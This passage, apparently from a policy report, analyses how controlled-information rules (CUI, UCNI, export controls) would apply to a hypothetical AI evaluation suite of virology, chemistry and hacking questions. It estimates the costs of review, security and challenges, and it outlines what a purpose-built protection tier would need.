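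The company might also struggle to tell which questions were CUI. Under the June 2026 draft of the contract rule, a contractor that finds what appears to be unmarked CUI must treat it as CUI until the contracting officer decides, according to Mayer Brown. A cautious company might treat the other 26 virology questions as CUI and later learn that no category covers them.

The paperwork would be cheap. The Federal Register estimates for the January 2025 draft are two hours at $80 an hour to read the form that lists a contract's CUI, and one hour at $76 to train each employee who handles CUI. A company with twelve such employees would spend $1,072, less than 1 percent of what a small company would spend on securing its computers in the first year.

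Suppose the vendor publishes a fix for the flaw on 1 June. The ten hacking tasks stop being CUI on 30 August, and the agency decides to release them. Nothing else in the suite changes. If the agency hadn't set a date or event for ending control, the tasks would have stayed controlled until it acted.

A virologist who isn't a US citizen joins the company to work on the biology questions. The questions stay in the same categories, but the virologist can start with only 68 of them: 26 virology questions, the 40 chemistry questions and the two public ones. The company may need an export licence to share the other four virology questions. The virologist has no need to know about guards at a weapons plant and no work-related reason to read the waste store questions or hacking tasks.

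A foreign engineer who needed every question to run the whole suite could read 95 of them, all except the classified question and the four export-controlled ones. Adding NOFORN to the hacking tasks would reduce this to 85. The CUI regulation discourages adding such limits out of habit. If an official has checked the agency's policy and still has significant doubt about whether a limit is appropriate, the official should leave it off.

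If someone posts the 99 unclassified questions online without the answers, the 13 ordinary CUI questions stay controlled, because a leak doesn't end CUI control. The status of the 14 UCNI questions is less clear. Under the Department of Energy rule, a reviewer can't control a document that anyone can find with an ordinary internet search, and the rule makes no explicit exception for leaks. The CUI regulation addresses leaks, but it also defers to the law behind each category. Until an official removes the UCNI markings, holders should keep protecting their copies.

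The leak damages the chemistry questions most. Developers' web crawlers may already have collected them, so the company writes new ones and publishes the old 40. It keeps its access rules for the virology questions, mainly to protect the answers, which didn't leak and would be more useful to an attacker than the questions.

### What a purpose-built tier would need

UCNI uses a narrow harm test, based on what a reader could do with the information. If six of the 30 virology answers would significantly help someone make a biological weapon, a similar test for biology would cover those six but not the other 24 or any of the chemistry.

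UCNI also offers a way to keep such a test current. The Secretary of Energy can add a substance to the rule's definition of nuclear material if it is used in making weapons and would be dangerous in the wrong hands. Information about the substance is still restricted only if it meets all five UCNI tests. An official could add a newly dangerous virus to a biological list in the same way, without restricting everything written about it.

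The main drawback would be the time required, as it was for the first UCNI rule. A narrow test would also leave gaps, as UCNI does for the waste store.

Neither CUI nor UCNI covers private copies. A law like the one on Safeguards Information could cover the company's six dangerous answers, though it would likely face a First Amendment challenge. A condition in a testing agreement would be easier to defend, but it would bind only companies that chose to sign.

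CUI rules require agencies to train staff when they start and at least every two years afterward, but only UCNI has reviewers who have passed a test.

If reviewers spent ten minutes on each of the suite's 100 questions and 100 answers, they would need about 33 hours. At $95 an hour, the rate the government's estimate uses for computer security work, the review would cost about $3,200. An expert virologist might charge more.

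Transcripts would cost much more to review. If each of the three models made ten attempts at every question, there would be 3,000 transcripts. Reading them all at the same speed would take 500 hours and cost $47,500. Reading only the 180 transcripts from the six dangerous virology questions would cost $2,850, but reviewers would miss any dangerous answers to the other questions.

CUI goes part of the way toward separate rules for questions, answers, methods and scores, because it encourages agencies to mark portions of a document separately. A new tier could require such marking. The six answers would get the strictest protection, while the company could publish the total scores, any harmless questions it no longer needed to hold out and, after a delay, its prompting methods.

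The company would have to change its test software so that each part was saved with the right label. If there is too much material to mark individually, the CUI regulation lets an agency instead display a notice when people log in to the system that holds it. This takes less work, but for 3,000 transcripts it would put a model's refusal under the same warning as a working protocol.

CUI comes closest to a mandatory expiry date, but it requires a date or event only where feasible. The new tier could require one for every item and let a reviewer renew it. The hacking tasks could expire after the fix, while the six virology answers might need renewal for decades. Rereading those six answers once a year would take about an hour. Mistakes would be a more serious problem. A reviewer could forget to renew an answer, which would then lose its protection while still dangerous. Reviewers could also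 renew everything automatically, which would make the dates pointless.

CUI has a basic security standard for contractors' computers, SP 800-171, and a stronger one, SP 800-172, so that security can match the danger. The government estimates that the stronger standard would cost a small company an extra $202,500 to set up and a fifth of that each year afterwards. For six answers, the set-up alone would cost $33,750 each. An agency could instead keep the answers on its own system and let the company's staff view them through remote desktops.

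CUI gives authorised holders a right of challenge, but without a fixed deadline. A new tier could adopt the 30-day limit that UCNI sets for answering access requests.

Outsiders should be able to bring challenges too. A virologist who can't get access to an answer may be best able to show that it is harmless or wrong. A challenge that took two officials an eight-hour day each would cost about $1,500 at the same hourly rate. Someone could overwhelm a small office by challenging every item, so officials would need a quick way to reject repeated challenges.

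The 40 chemistry questions don't belong in a tier for dangerous information, but they still need a separate rule to keep them out of model training data. Neither scheme has one, although the January 2025 draft's limits on how contractors use government information would have helped with government tests. The company could write a similar limit into its contracts with the firms that host the models. This would be easy where the host already offers such terms, but the company might have trouble proving that a host had broken them.
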